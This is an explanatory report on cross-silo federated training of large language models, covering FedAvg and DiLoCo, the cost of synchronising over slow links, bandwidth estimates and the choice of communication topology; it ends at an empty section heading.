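# Cross-silo federated training of large language models over slow links: communication savings and their limits

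## What is cross-silo federated training of a language model?

Cross-silo federated training lets several institutions train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own computers and, usually, its own data. The participating institutions or sites, called silos, might be hospitals, banks, national laboratories or university computing centres. Each silo trains a full copy of the model on its own machines. From time to time, the silos send the changes they have made to the model, but not their raw data, over long-distance links to a server that averages the changes. Every silo then updates its copy with the average and continues training.

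### How a language model learns

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses the text so far and its parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters until those probabilities fit real text.

That requires a measure of how badly the model predicts, usually the loss. The loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving every parameter a little in the direction opposite to its gradient entry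 lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move.

Calculating the gradient over an entire corpus for every update would take far too much compute, so each update uses a batch, a small sample of the text. One training step computes the gradient on one batch and updates the parameters once. According to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), training usually has two stages: pretraining, which optimises a model from scratch or from a weak starting point on massive amounts of text, and fine-tuning, which then adapts it to particular tasks.

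Even one batch is usually too much for a single chip. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) describes data-parallel training, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own slice of the batch. The system then averages the gradients of all replicas and applies the average. Every replica starts each step with identical weights and applies the same update, so the replicas stay identical, a point that *Agora* (2026), an account of pretraining over the internet, emphasizes in its description of ordinary training. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. The replicas must exchange gradients at every step, which the fast network inside a data centre can handle. The rest of this report uses central training, meaning one model trained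 in one place in this way, as its baseline.

To compare finished models, researchers compute the loss on text held out of training. Many papers convert this evaluation loss to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 20,000 steps and measured a perplexity of 28.2 after central training and 34.7 after training across three supercomputers. The second perplexity is 23% higher, which corresponds to a loss of 3.55 instead of 3.34, a gap of 0.21 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). For small gaps, a difference of 0.01 nats in loss is about a 1% difference in perplexity. Both measures depend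 on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so figures from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

### From averaging gradients to averaging models

The term "federated learning" comes from Google researchers who wanted to train on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed Federated Averaging (FedAvg), a small rearrangement of ordinary training, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

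Suppose that participant *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* training examples, and that its gradient at the current shared weights *w* is *g*ₖ. Averaging gradients, with learning rate η, gives

*w*(new) = *w* − η Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *g*ₖ

The same result comes from letting each participant take the step alone, *w*ₖ = *w* − η*g*ₖ, and then averaging the models:

*w*(new) = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

With the second form of update, a participant can take more than one step. In FedAvg, each participant takes many steps on its own data before the server averages the models. Engineers using the same procedure inside data centres call it local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic rule for taking steps.

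With more than one local step, the two forms no longer give the same result. Suppose a model has a single parameter *w*, currently 0, and a learning rate of 0.1, and that two silos, A and B, hold equal amounts of data. A's gradient is *w* − 10 and B's is 3*w* + 6. At 0 the gradients are −10 and 6, which average to −2, so central training moves the parameter to 0.2. If each silo takes that step alone, A reaches 1 and B reaches −0.6, which also average to 0.2. If both take a second step before merging, A reaches 1.9 and B reaches −1.02, which average to 0.44, while a second central step would reach 0.36. The results differ because each silo computed its second gradient at its own parameter value, and the average of those gradients is not the gradient at the average value.

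Averaging the weights of two good neural networks can produce a very bad one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network. This is why every round of FedAvg begins by sending all participants the same model.

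McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor with about five million parameters on ten million public social-media posts, treating each of more than 500,000 authors as a separate participant and drawing 200 of them per round. Averaging gradients took 820 rounds of communication to reach 10.5% accuracy, while FedAvg took 35. DiLoCo, the recipe that most low-communication training of large language models now follows, keeps FedAvg's local steps and averaging but changes how the average updates the shared model.

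### Phones and institutions

FedAvg was designed for phones, as was much of the research that followed, but organisations soon became interested too. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two cases. In cross-device learning, the participants are up to ten billion phones or other small devices. Only a fraction are available at any moment, 5% or more may drop out during a round, and each will probably take part only once. In cross-silo learning, there are typically between 2 and 100 participants. They are almost always available, the coordinator can identify each one, and each can carry information from one round to the next. A silo can therefore keep the running statistics that its optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) collects over many steps, which a phone that takes part only once cannot do.

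Silos also have far stronger hardware, though the range is wide. In their paper on *Photon*, a system for federated pretraining, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) envisage small organisations with one to eight high-performance accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) each. At the other end of the range, national laboratories contribute whole supercomputers.

### Why institutions train together

One reason to train across silos is that some data is not allowed to leave the site that holds it. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, explain that data in US laboratories, hospitals and companies may be proprietary, classified, export-controlled, or covered by health-privacy law or the EU's data-protection regulation. Their main example is a collaboration between three nuclear-weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The laboratories first tested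 federated software by continuing to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on scientific preprints posted after Llama 3's training data ended. They later moved the system to classified machines and trained on proprietary data spread across the three sites.

Federated training keeps each participant's data local, but the model updates can still reveal something about the text used to produce them. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that in a simple model that only counts words, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words a user typed. Large neural networks are harder to attack, but attacks on them exist, and Kotevska and colleagues treat the remaining leakage as a risk to manage with further controls and release reviews.

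The other reason is that a group's computing time may be split among several facilities. Public supercomputing centres award time separately for each facility, and each award has its own queue and expiry date. An academic group may hold enough time in total to pretrain a model but not enough at any one facility. Palanciyan and colleagues pooled awards on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. They trained on C4, a public collection of web pages, and every site held an identical copy, so the data did not require federated training.

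The two motives, pooling chips and using private data, tend to apply to different stages of training. Pretraining from scratch takes more text than most institutions own, and a group that relies on public text needs chips rather than permission. Private data matter more when an institution wants to adapt an existing model. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, idle GPUs across institutions motivate the plan for pretraining, and data governance comes in with fine-tuning. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* argues that private data matter for pretraining too, because most of the world's text sits with private owners who will not share it and no organisation has the rights to enough of it alone. Little work has tested what federated pretraining could gain from that text. In *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xu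 and colleagues (2026) found that federated research still deals mostly with fine-tuning, and they built their own four test scenarios from public datasets.

### The practitioners' complaint

Some people who work on federated learning between institutions doubt that researchers are solving the right problems. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people from client organisations, software platforms and research groups, mostly in healthcare and finance. They compared how often 12 challenges came up in the interviews and in the 200 most-cited papers on the subject. The papers concentrate on reducing communication and coping with data that differ between sites, but few interviewees named communication as a major problem. Interviewees talked instead about organisations that had never heard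 of federated learning, privacy law that varies by state and country, trust between partners, and who gains from the shared model. One platform developer said that "the main bottlenecks are often organizational or contractual rather than technical."

Many of the interviewees who did raise differences in data meant differences in quantity. A partner with little data gains the most from a joint model, and the others resent it. Kuo and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the variety of applications, low investment by the organisations involved, and the tendency to treat cross-silo learning as cross-device learning with fewer participants.

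The complaint is justified for the projects it came from, but those were small. One interviewee described datasets of dozens to low hundreds of items per institution, and only two of the 21 interviewees gave large language models as their background. The models in such small projects take little bandwidth to send. There is also a selection effect, because a project that ends during contract negotiations never reaches the stage where a slow link would matter. The weapons-laboratory work is a better guide to language models. Kotevska and colleagues agree that federations fail most often because people and institutions coordinate poorly, but they found that once training ran at scale, synchronous communication between server and sites accounted for most of the failures and wasted time.

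Another interview finding is that client organisations want proof that the federated model is as good as a central one, but the law that pushed them towards federation also forbids them to pool their data and train the central model. Measured comparisons therefore have to use data that can legally be pooled.

### Three settings under one name

Most of those comparisons come from groups that are not silos in the sense used in the interviews. The confusion goes back to the definition, since Avent and colleagues already counted both separate organisations and one company's scattered data centres as cross-silo. There are three settings to distinguish.

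In cross-silo federated training, institutions that know one another and hold private data train a language model together under contract. Nobody chose how the data is split among them.

When one owner has several data centres, it doesn't need to keep data secret between them and can divide the training text among them as it likes. It trains across sites to use chips that are far apart and to keep training when some of them fail. The leading example is *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers trained models of up to 9 billion parameters using replicas that need not wait for one another.

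In open participation over the internet, anyone with suitable hardware may join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model pretrained this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants typically brought at least eight top-end GPUs and earned rewards through a blockchain. The organisers could not assume that participants were honest, so a validator measured whether each contribution lowered the loss, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. The validator must be able to read the text to make this check.

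| Run | Who trains | Data | How the data reach the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotevska and colleagues, software tests | three weapons laboratories | recent scientific preprints | an even three-way split |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | three public supercomputers | public web text | shuffled blocks, on demand |
| Douillard and colleagues | one company | text and images | a separate share for each replica |
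| Lidin and colleagues | open to anyone | public web text, plus a small curated mix | assigned subsets that may overlap |

Most large experiments belong to the last two settings, and the public text they use is usually divided among the silos more or less at random. Their results on communication carry over well to institutions, because the size of an update depends on the model and not on the text behind it. Their results on quality carry over less well. When text is divided at random, the expected loss on one silo's share equals the loss on the whole for any given set of weights, and the silos' local steps pull in roughly the same direction. Statisticians call such shares IID (independent and identically distributed). A cancer hospital and a physics laboratory do not hold random shares of one corpus, and how much their differences reduce quality is a separate question. The weapons laboratories'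 software tests do not answer it, because the preprints were divided into equal parts and not by speciality.

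## Why does communication take most of the time when institutions train together?

Model size, link speed and the length of a training step are enough to estimate how long silos will wait for one another. Silos training a model with a few billion parameters over ordinary internet links would spend more than 98% of their time waiting if they averaged their gradients at every step, as central training does.

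### The cost of one synchronisation

In each synchronisation, a silo shares one number for every parameter. The amount of data it contributes, called the payload, is therefore the number of parameters times the bytes per number. Training software commonly uses 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, so a model with 7 billion parameters has a payload of 14 GB. With 32-bit numbers, every transfer below would be twice as large.

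The silos then need an all-reduce, an operation in which everyone contributes a list of numbers and everyone ends up with the average. The usual method is a ring. Suppose four silos stand in a circle and each cuts its 14 GB gradient into four chunks of 3.5 GB. In the first round, every silo sends one chunk to the neighbour on its right and receives a different chunk from the left, which it adds to its own copy of that chunk. In the next round it passes on the chunk it has just added to. After three rounds, each silo holds one chunk that contains the complete sum from all four. Three more rounds carry the finished chunks around the circle until every silo has all of them. Each silo has now sent six chunks, or 21 GB. For M silos the rule is

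data sent per silo = 2 × (M − 1)/M × payload

The multiplier is 1 for two silos and 1.5 for four, and it stays below 2 however many join. An exact average can't do better, because in any all-reduce at least one participant has to send and receive this much data, as Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) note in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Dividing this amount of data by the link speed and adding the delay on the line gives the shortest possible time for one synchronisation.

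Sani and colleagues designed Photon assuming that each silo has an internet connection averaging 2.5 Gbit/s. At that speed, sending 21 GB (168 Gbit) takes about 67 seconds.

Compute utilisation is the share of total time that goes into computing:

utilisation = (H × *t*_step) / (H × *t*_step + *t*_sync)

Here H is the number of steps between synchronisations, *t*_step is the time for one step and *t*_sync is the time for one synchronisation. If a silo's chips need 1 second per step and the silos synchronise at every step (H = 1), utilisation is 1/(1 + 67), or about 1.5%. A run of 100,000 steps would then take 79 days, of which 28 hours would be computing.

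Better chips would hardly change this, because halving the step time saves half a second out of 68. Communicating while the chips compute, a common technique inside data centres, also helps little, because at most 1 of the 67 seconds of communication can overlap with the computing. Large savings have to come from reducing *t*_sync or increasing H. As Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025) point out in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, a synchronisation takes the same time whether it follows one step or a hundred, so a larger H spreads that time over more computing.

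### How fast the links would have to be

Researchers at Google have instead estimated how much bandwidth would keep the chips busy. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that schedules each layer's forward pass (which calculates the model's predictions), backward pass (which calculates the gradient) and gradient exchange. It counts only the bandwidth between data centres. Charles and colleagues later used it to simulate training for two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the bandwidth at which data-parallel training reaches 50% utilisation.

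| Model | Gradient at 2 bytes per parameter | Time per step | Bandwidth for 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2 GB | 0.1 s | 86.8 Gbit/s |
| 10 billion | 20 GB | 0.8 s | 104.8 Gbit/s |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 4.9 s | 184.2 Gbit/s |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 810 GB | 26 s | 126.5 Gbit/s |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 20 s | 323.8 Gbit/s |

The bandwidth a model needs depends on the size of its gradient divided by the time per step. The 405-billion-parameter model needs less bandwidth than the 100-billion one because its gradient is four times as large but its steps take more than five times as long. DeepSeek-V3 needs the most because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only about 35 billion of the 671 billion parameters. Its steps are therefore short for a model of its size, but the silos still have to share the gradient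 for all the parameters.

These figures are lower than the ring formula gives. For four silos and a 10-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 30 GB in 0.8 seconds, or 300 Gbit/s, against 104.8 Gbit/s in the simulation. The simulation is probably lower because it overlaps communication with computation. At 50% utilisation, a 0.8-second step takes 1.6 seconds, and moving 20 GB once in that time takes 100 Gbit/s, close to the simulated figure. The formula assumes that each silo sends 30 GB and computes nothing while sending. Real silos should need a bandwidth somewhere between the two figures, both of which are far beyond a 2.5 Gbit/s connection.

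Simulations of training over slow links agree closely with the arithmetic. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues estimated that training a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens takes 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth and 109 hours at 1 Gbit/s, a utilisation of 0.6%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) targets single GPUs on consumer connections of roughly 50 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s. It reports a simulated utilisation of 1% at both 100 and 200 Mbit/s for eight such workers training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One full exchange at 200 Mbit/s took about as long as 90 training steps.

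### Links inside and between sites

Single links inside data centres typically run at 100 to 400 Gbit/s, while connections between regions run at 0.8 to 40 Gbit/s, according to Sani and colleagues. Even 40 Gbit/s is below every figure in the table above. The group's test sites in England, Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra were connected to one another at 0.8 to 8 Gbit/s.

Comparing single links understates the gap, because a data centre uses many at once. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, describes a current Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs and 72 network ports of 400 Gbit/s, or 28.8 Tbit/s in total. At that speed, the 21 GB of the four-silo example would leave the rack in 6 milliseconds instead of 67 seconds, and utilisation would be above 99%. This is why a training method that works well in one building fails between four institutions.

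Data parallelism makes the silos communicate less often than other ways of dividing the work would. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the options. Data parallelism needs one exchange per step. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, needs an exchange for every piece of the batch wherever one group hands over to the next. Tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications between chips, needs an exchange after every one or two of them. A silo can use all three on its own fast network.

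### Server, all-to-all or ring

Instead of using a ring, many federations compute the average on a central server, called the parameter server. Silos can also send their updates directly to all the others, and each then computes the average itself. The table compares the three methods for the four-silo example, assuming that every participant, including the server, has a 2.5 Gbit/s connection.

| | Parameter server | All-to-all | Ring |
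|---|---|---|---|
| Each silo sends | 14 GB | 42 GB | 21 GB |
| Busiest machine sends | 56 GB (the server) | 42 GB | 21 GB |
| Time per synchronisation | 358 s | 134 s | 67 s |
| If a silo drops out | the server averages the rest | the others average what they have | the exchange fails and has to restart |
| Silos connect to one another | no | yes | yes |

The server is slow in this example because it has to receive four 14 GB updates and send four copies of the result over one connection. If the server had 10 Gbit/s, the silos' own connections would become the bottleneck, and the time would fall to 90 seconds. The server's load grows in proportion to the number of silos, whereas the load on a silo in a ring barely grows.

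Sani and colleagues compared the three methods on a model with 125 million parameters, with 512 local steps between exchanges. With two silos, communication took 0.3% of the time using either a ring or all-to-all exchange, and 1.2% using a server. With 16 silos, it took 0.6% using the ring, 4.5% using all-to-all exchange and 9.1% using the server. The choice of method makes little difference for a model that small with such infrequent exchanges, but a model with 7 billion parameters sends 56 times as much data in each exchange.

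The ring's weakness is that it depends on every link. All silos work through the rounds together, so the slowest link sets the speed for everyone. If one of the four links ran at 0.8 Gbit/s, the synchronisation would take 210 seconds, however fast the other three were. In Sani and colleagues' ring of five sites, the link between Maharashtra and Quebec slowed the rest. Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that a single broken link can also abort the whole operation and force a retry. A server, by contrast, can average whatever has arrived and continue.

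The order of the ring, or the shape of the network more generally, is therefore worth choosing with care. Silos near one another may exchange data faster than either can reach a central server. *Throughput-Optimal Topology Design for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that take measured network speeds and find a pattern of connections that completes the most rounds per hour. On realistic internet networks where each silo had a 10 Gbit/s connection, training ran nine times as fast as with a central server, and the advantage was larger with slower connections.

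Privacy rules, rather than the network, often determine how institutions exchange model updates. Both the ring and the all-to-all exchange require machines at one institution to send updates directly to machines at another, which the rules may forbid. The institutions must then use a server, which one of them or a trusted third party can run. The hospitals and laboratories with the strongest reasons to federate are therefore likely to use the method that scales worst, unless they pay for a fast connection at the server.

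### Latency and software

Latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, matters much less than bandwidth here. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the delay is at least 37 milliseconds over the 7,400 km between the most distant of the three supercomputers that trained a model together. Six rounds of a ring over such distances would add about 0.2 seconds to the 67 seconds.

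Latency reduces the speed that software gets out of a link. TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable transfers, limits how much data a sender can have in transit before the receiver confirms its arrival. On a long route the confirmations come back late, so the sender spends most of its time idle. *Understanding Communication Backends in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Ziashahabi, He and Avestimehr, 2026) measured the effect between Amazon's data centres. A single connection from northern California carried 133 MB/s to Oregon, 39 MB/s to Virginia and only 6.9 MB/s to Bahrain, where the latency was 111 milliseconds. Many connections at once carried 573, 557 and 444 MB/s over the same routes, which for Bahrain is about 64 times the speed of a single connection.

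For a 14 GB payload, that is the difference between 32 seconds and 34 minutes. Opening many connections would easily avoid the delay, but the usual software often doesn't open them. Many federated systems send their updates with gRPC, a general-purpose library for messages between servers, whose standard Python version puts all traffic on one connection. Opening several channels restores the speed but uses more memory, because the server keeps a separate copy of the model for each transfer under way. Sending a 14 GB model to four silos at once would take about 56 GB of memory for the copies alone.

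Ziashahabi and colleagues compared the speed of gRPC with that of MPI, the standard messaging system on supercomputers, and PyTorch RPC, which is part of the PyTorch machine-learning framework. They used one server, seven clients and models of up to 307 million parameters. Within one building, the network was so fast that the bottleneck was serialisation, the conversion of the model into a stream of bytes. Serialisation accounted for up to 86% of gRPC's delay, and training the largest model took about nine times as long with gRPC as with the faster libraries. Between continents, the number of connections mattered most, and PyTorch RPC was usually the fastest, with MPI close behind.

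But the fast options suit institutions badly. MPI is designed for a fixed set of machines on one tightly managed network, and PyTorch RPC needs open, stable paths between machines. Ziashahabi and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which the server uploads the model once to Amazon's S3 cloud storage and uses gRPC only to tell the clients where to find it. Each client then downloads the file over many connections. For the largest model sent between continents, this was 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast as plain gRPC, and the server's memory use did not grow with the number of clients. A federation that uses the hybrid has to accept that its updates pass through a commercial cloud, though they are encrypted in transit.

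The largest payload in these tests was 1.24 GB, less than a tenth of the 14 GB in the four-silo example, so the exact ratios may not hold for language models trained from scratch. Their direction should still hold, since copies, conversions and idle connections all take more time as the payload grows. The 67 seconds in the example is a best case, since it assumes the software can use the link's full bandwidth.

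### When communication does not dominate

The problem mostly disappears for small models. Training took almost all the time for the two smallest models that Ziashahabi and colleagues tried, with 0.6 and 5 million parameters, when the participants were close together, whichever library carried the updates. Their clients worked through all their data once between exchanges. If the silos synchronise at every step, though, the limit on model size is low. Epoch AI calculates that an office connection of 10 Gbit/s with 100 milliseconds of latency can move the gradient of a model with at most 560 million parameters in a second.

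Longer steps also help. In the four-silo example, utilisation would reach 90% if each step took about ten minutes instead of one second. A silo can lengthen its steps by processing more text in each one. In simulations by Koneputugodage and colleagues, doubling the text per step raised utilisation from 21% to 34% for 16 workers that synchronised every 100 steps over 100 Mbit/s links. Beyond a certain size, however, a larger batch makes the gradient more precise but adds little to what the model learns from each step. In the same study's actual training runs, 16 replicas exchanged gradients at every step and trained on 10 billion tokens. Their perplexity worsened from 17.2 with the smaller batch to 18.2 with the larger one, which allowed only half as many updates.

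High utilisation can also result from slow chips. If the four silos replaced their hardware with machines a hundred times slower, a step would take 100 seconds and utilisation would rise to 60%, but the run would take more than twice as long. Comparisons between systems should therefore include total training time as well as utilisation.

The remaining option is to build a faster network. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, ten thousand times as many as in the four-silo example, and the sites average their gradients after every step, as in ordinary central training. Each link carries 6 Pbit/s (6 million Gbit/s), about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. A synchronisation takes about 220 milliseconds against steps of nearly 5 seconds, so utilisation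 is about 96% even if communication and computation do not overlap. Nvidia has tested this kind of training with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the 23 data centres. For a company already spending tens of billions of dollars on the sites, linking them is a minor expense. A group of universities or hospitals has no such budget and has to use connections it already shares with everyone else on campus.

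## How can replicas train apart and merge only every few hundred steps?

Institutions that cannot pay for faster links can use their existing links less often by letting each silo take hundreds of training steps between synchronisations. However, the replicas drift further apart the longer they train alone, and averaging models that have drifted far apart may produce a poor model. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, as a way to keep the average good over hundreds of local steps.

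### One round of DiLoCo

In the formulas below, *w* is the shared model, M is the number of silos and H is the synchronisation interval.

1. Every silo starts from the same shared weights *w*.
2. Silo *m* trains alone for H steps on its own data and ends at weights *w*ₘ.
3. The silo subtracts its result from its starting point to get its outer gradient, Δₘ = *w* − *w*ₘ.
4. The silos average their outer gradients: Δ = (1/M) Σ Δₘ.
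5. The outer optimiser adds the average to a running sum of past outer gradients, the momentum *v*, and then moves the shared model:
 *v*(new) = μ*v* + Δ
 *w*(new) = *w* − α(Δ + μ*v*(new))
6. Every silo replaces its own weights with *w*(new), and the next round begins.

Each silo takes its local steps with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameter. It also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

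The outer gradient is called a gradient because the outer optimiser uses it as one. It points from the trained weights back to the starting weights, so subtracting it moves the shared model towards the weights the silos reached. Charles and colleagues note that it is generally not the gradient of any function, so the theory of ordinary gradient descent does not fully cover the outer step.

The rule in step 5 is Nesterov momentum, in which α is the outer learning rate and μ sets how much of the old momentum carries over to each round. Douillard and colleagues used α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. If the silos' average movement were the same in every round, *v* would grow until each outer step was α/(1 − μ) = 7 times as long as that movement.

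The two-silo example from the first section shows the effect, with plain gradient steps instead of AdamW. The silos' combined loss is lowest at *w* = 1. After two local steps from 0, the silos' average is 0.44, which FedAvg takes as the new shared parameter. DiLoCo moves the parameter to 0.7 × (0.44 + 0.9 × 0.44) = 0.59. After a second round, FedAvg is at 0.73 and DiLoCo at 1.15. After a third, FedAvg is at 0.91, while DiLoCo has overshot to 1.56. Momentum speeds up progress when successive rounds move the model in the same direction, but it can carry the model too far, so the outer learning rate needs tuning.

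The outer step needs no server. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), implementations typically store the momentum on every replica. All replicas receive the same average and apply the same formula, so their copies of *v* and *w* stay identical. The replicas can therefore do the averaging among themselves in a ring. With or without a server, the payload is the same size as a gradient.

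### What DiLoCo changes in FedAvg

FedAvg is the special case with no momentum (μ = 0) and an outer learning rate of 1. Step 5 then reduces to

*w*(new) = *w* − (1/M) Σ (*w* − *w*ₘ) = (1/M) Σ *w*ₘ

which is the plain average of the silos' models. An outer learning rate below 1, still without momentum, would place the new model part of the way between the old one and that average. Douillard and colleagues kept FedAvg's weighting by number of examples when the shares of data differed in kind, because some shares were then much larger than others, and used equal weights when they split the data at random.

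DiLoCo took its two-level structure from FedOpt, a 2021 federated learning template that allows any inner and outer optimiser. Douillard and colleagues found only one earlier method, FedMom, that used Nesterov momentum as the outer optimiser. FedMom was tested on a small recurrent network, with two replicas that synchronised every 20 steps. DiLoCo replaced FedMom's plain gradient steps inside each silo with AdamW and synchronised every 500 steps.

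It also keeps each silo's AdamW averages from one round to the next, which Charles and colleagues call the important difference from FedOpt. The averages stay within the silo. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising them too, but this tripled the payload, to 42 GB in the four-silo example, without significantly improving quality.

In one comparison of outer optimisers, plain gradient descent (which amounts to FedAvg) and Adam both did poorly next to Nesterov momentum, and Adam was unstable. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, measured the benefit of Nesterov momentum over plain averaging with four replicas that synchronised every 50 steps. Nesterov momentum lowered perplexity from 14.90 to 13.71 for a model with 400 million parameters, and from 13.67 to 12.51 for one with 1 billion. The benefit shrinks when the replicas train apart for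 longer. With 150 million parameters and 1,000 local steps, both methods reached about 18.2.

Outer momentum helps even with a single replica. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the replica takes H ordinary steps, treats the resulting change in its weights as an outer gradient and uses it to take an outer step. Douillard and colleagues found that one replica trained this way learned faster and ended with a better model than one trained normally. Some of DiLoCo's quality therefore comes from the outer optimiser rather than from merging replicas.

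### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4. They used 8 replicas in most runs and up to 64 in others. In the main experiment, they trained the 150-million-parameter model centrally for 24,000 steps, then gave a copy to each of 8 replicas, which trained for 128 rounds of 500 steps.

| Method, after the shared start | Exchanges between replicas | Relative time | Relative compute and data | Perplexity |
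|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | none | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Central training, batch 8 times as large | every step | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | every 500 steps | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | none | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo reportedly matched or beat central training while communicating 500 times less. The saving is real, because each exchange has the same payload as a gradient exchange and there were 500 times fewer of them. The quality comparison is weaker, because central training wastes much of its text when the batch is this large. Each replica processed about half a million tokens per step, so the eight together processed roughly 270 billion tokens after the shared start. A common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, would give a model of this size 3 billion. In the last row, the same compute and data, spent on more steps with smaller batches,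 gave a better model than either method.

The shared start mattered little, since replicas that began from random weights ended with a perplexity only about 0.1 higher. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that the leading models of the time had about a thousand times as many parameters as theirs, so the experiments showed that the recipe worked for their models but not that it would work for the largest ones.

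### How the saving grows with the interval

The utilisation formula from the previous section shows how long the interval has to be. For a target utilisation *u*, it rearranges to

H = *u*/(1 − *u*) × *t*_sync/*t*_step

The four silos in the example need 1 second per step and 67 seconds per synchronisation over a ring. They reach 50% utilisation if they synchronise every 67 steps and 95% if they synchronise about every 1,280. The table covers a run of 100,000 steps, which takes 28 hours of computing alone. The last column assumes that the silos synchronise through a central server with the same 2.5 Gbit/s connection, which takes 358 seconds each time.

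| Steps between synchronisations (H) | Synchronisations | Utilisation, ring | Total time, ring | Utilisation, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.5% | 79 days | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 13% | 8.9 days | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 60% | 46 hours | 22% |
| 500 | 200 | 88% | 32 hours | 58% |
| 1,280 | 78 | 95% | 29 hours | 78% |

Merging every 100 steps instead of every step saves 77 days. Going from 100 to 500 steps saves another 15 hours, and going from 500 to 1,280 saves a little over 2 more. Silos that use a ring therefore have little reason to go far beyond 500 steps. Silos that must use a server, often because of privacy rules, still spend 42% of their time waiting at 500 steps, so they have a much stronger reason to merge less often.

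Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that DiLoCo needs for three much larger models. Each cell of the next table gives the bandwidth in Gbit/s needed for 50% utilisation, then for 95%.

| Steps between synchronisations (H) | 10 billion parameters | Llama 3, 405 billion | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | 104.8 / 222.3 | 126.5 / 323.8 | 323.8 / 686.6 |
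| 10 | 16.0 / 152.6 | 19.3 / 184.2 | 49.4 / 390.7 |
| 50 | 3.0 / 41.0 | 3.6 / 59.6 | 7.5 / 126.5 |
| 100 | 1.4 / 23.3 | 2.0 / 33.9 | 4.3 / 72.0 |
| 300 | 0.5 / 9.1 | 0.7 / 13.3 | 1.7 / 28.1 |

With 300 local steps, even DeepSeek-V3 would reach 50% utilisation over the example's 2.5 Gbit/s connection. For the 10-billion-parameter model, an interval of 300 steps cuts the bandwidth needed for 50% utilisation by a factor of about 200, but the bandwidth needed for 95% by a factor of only 24. This is probably because the simulator lets an exchange overlap with the computation of one step, which helps data-parallel training at every step but DiLoCo only once per interval.

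### Choosing the interval and the outer learning rate

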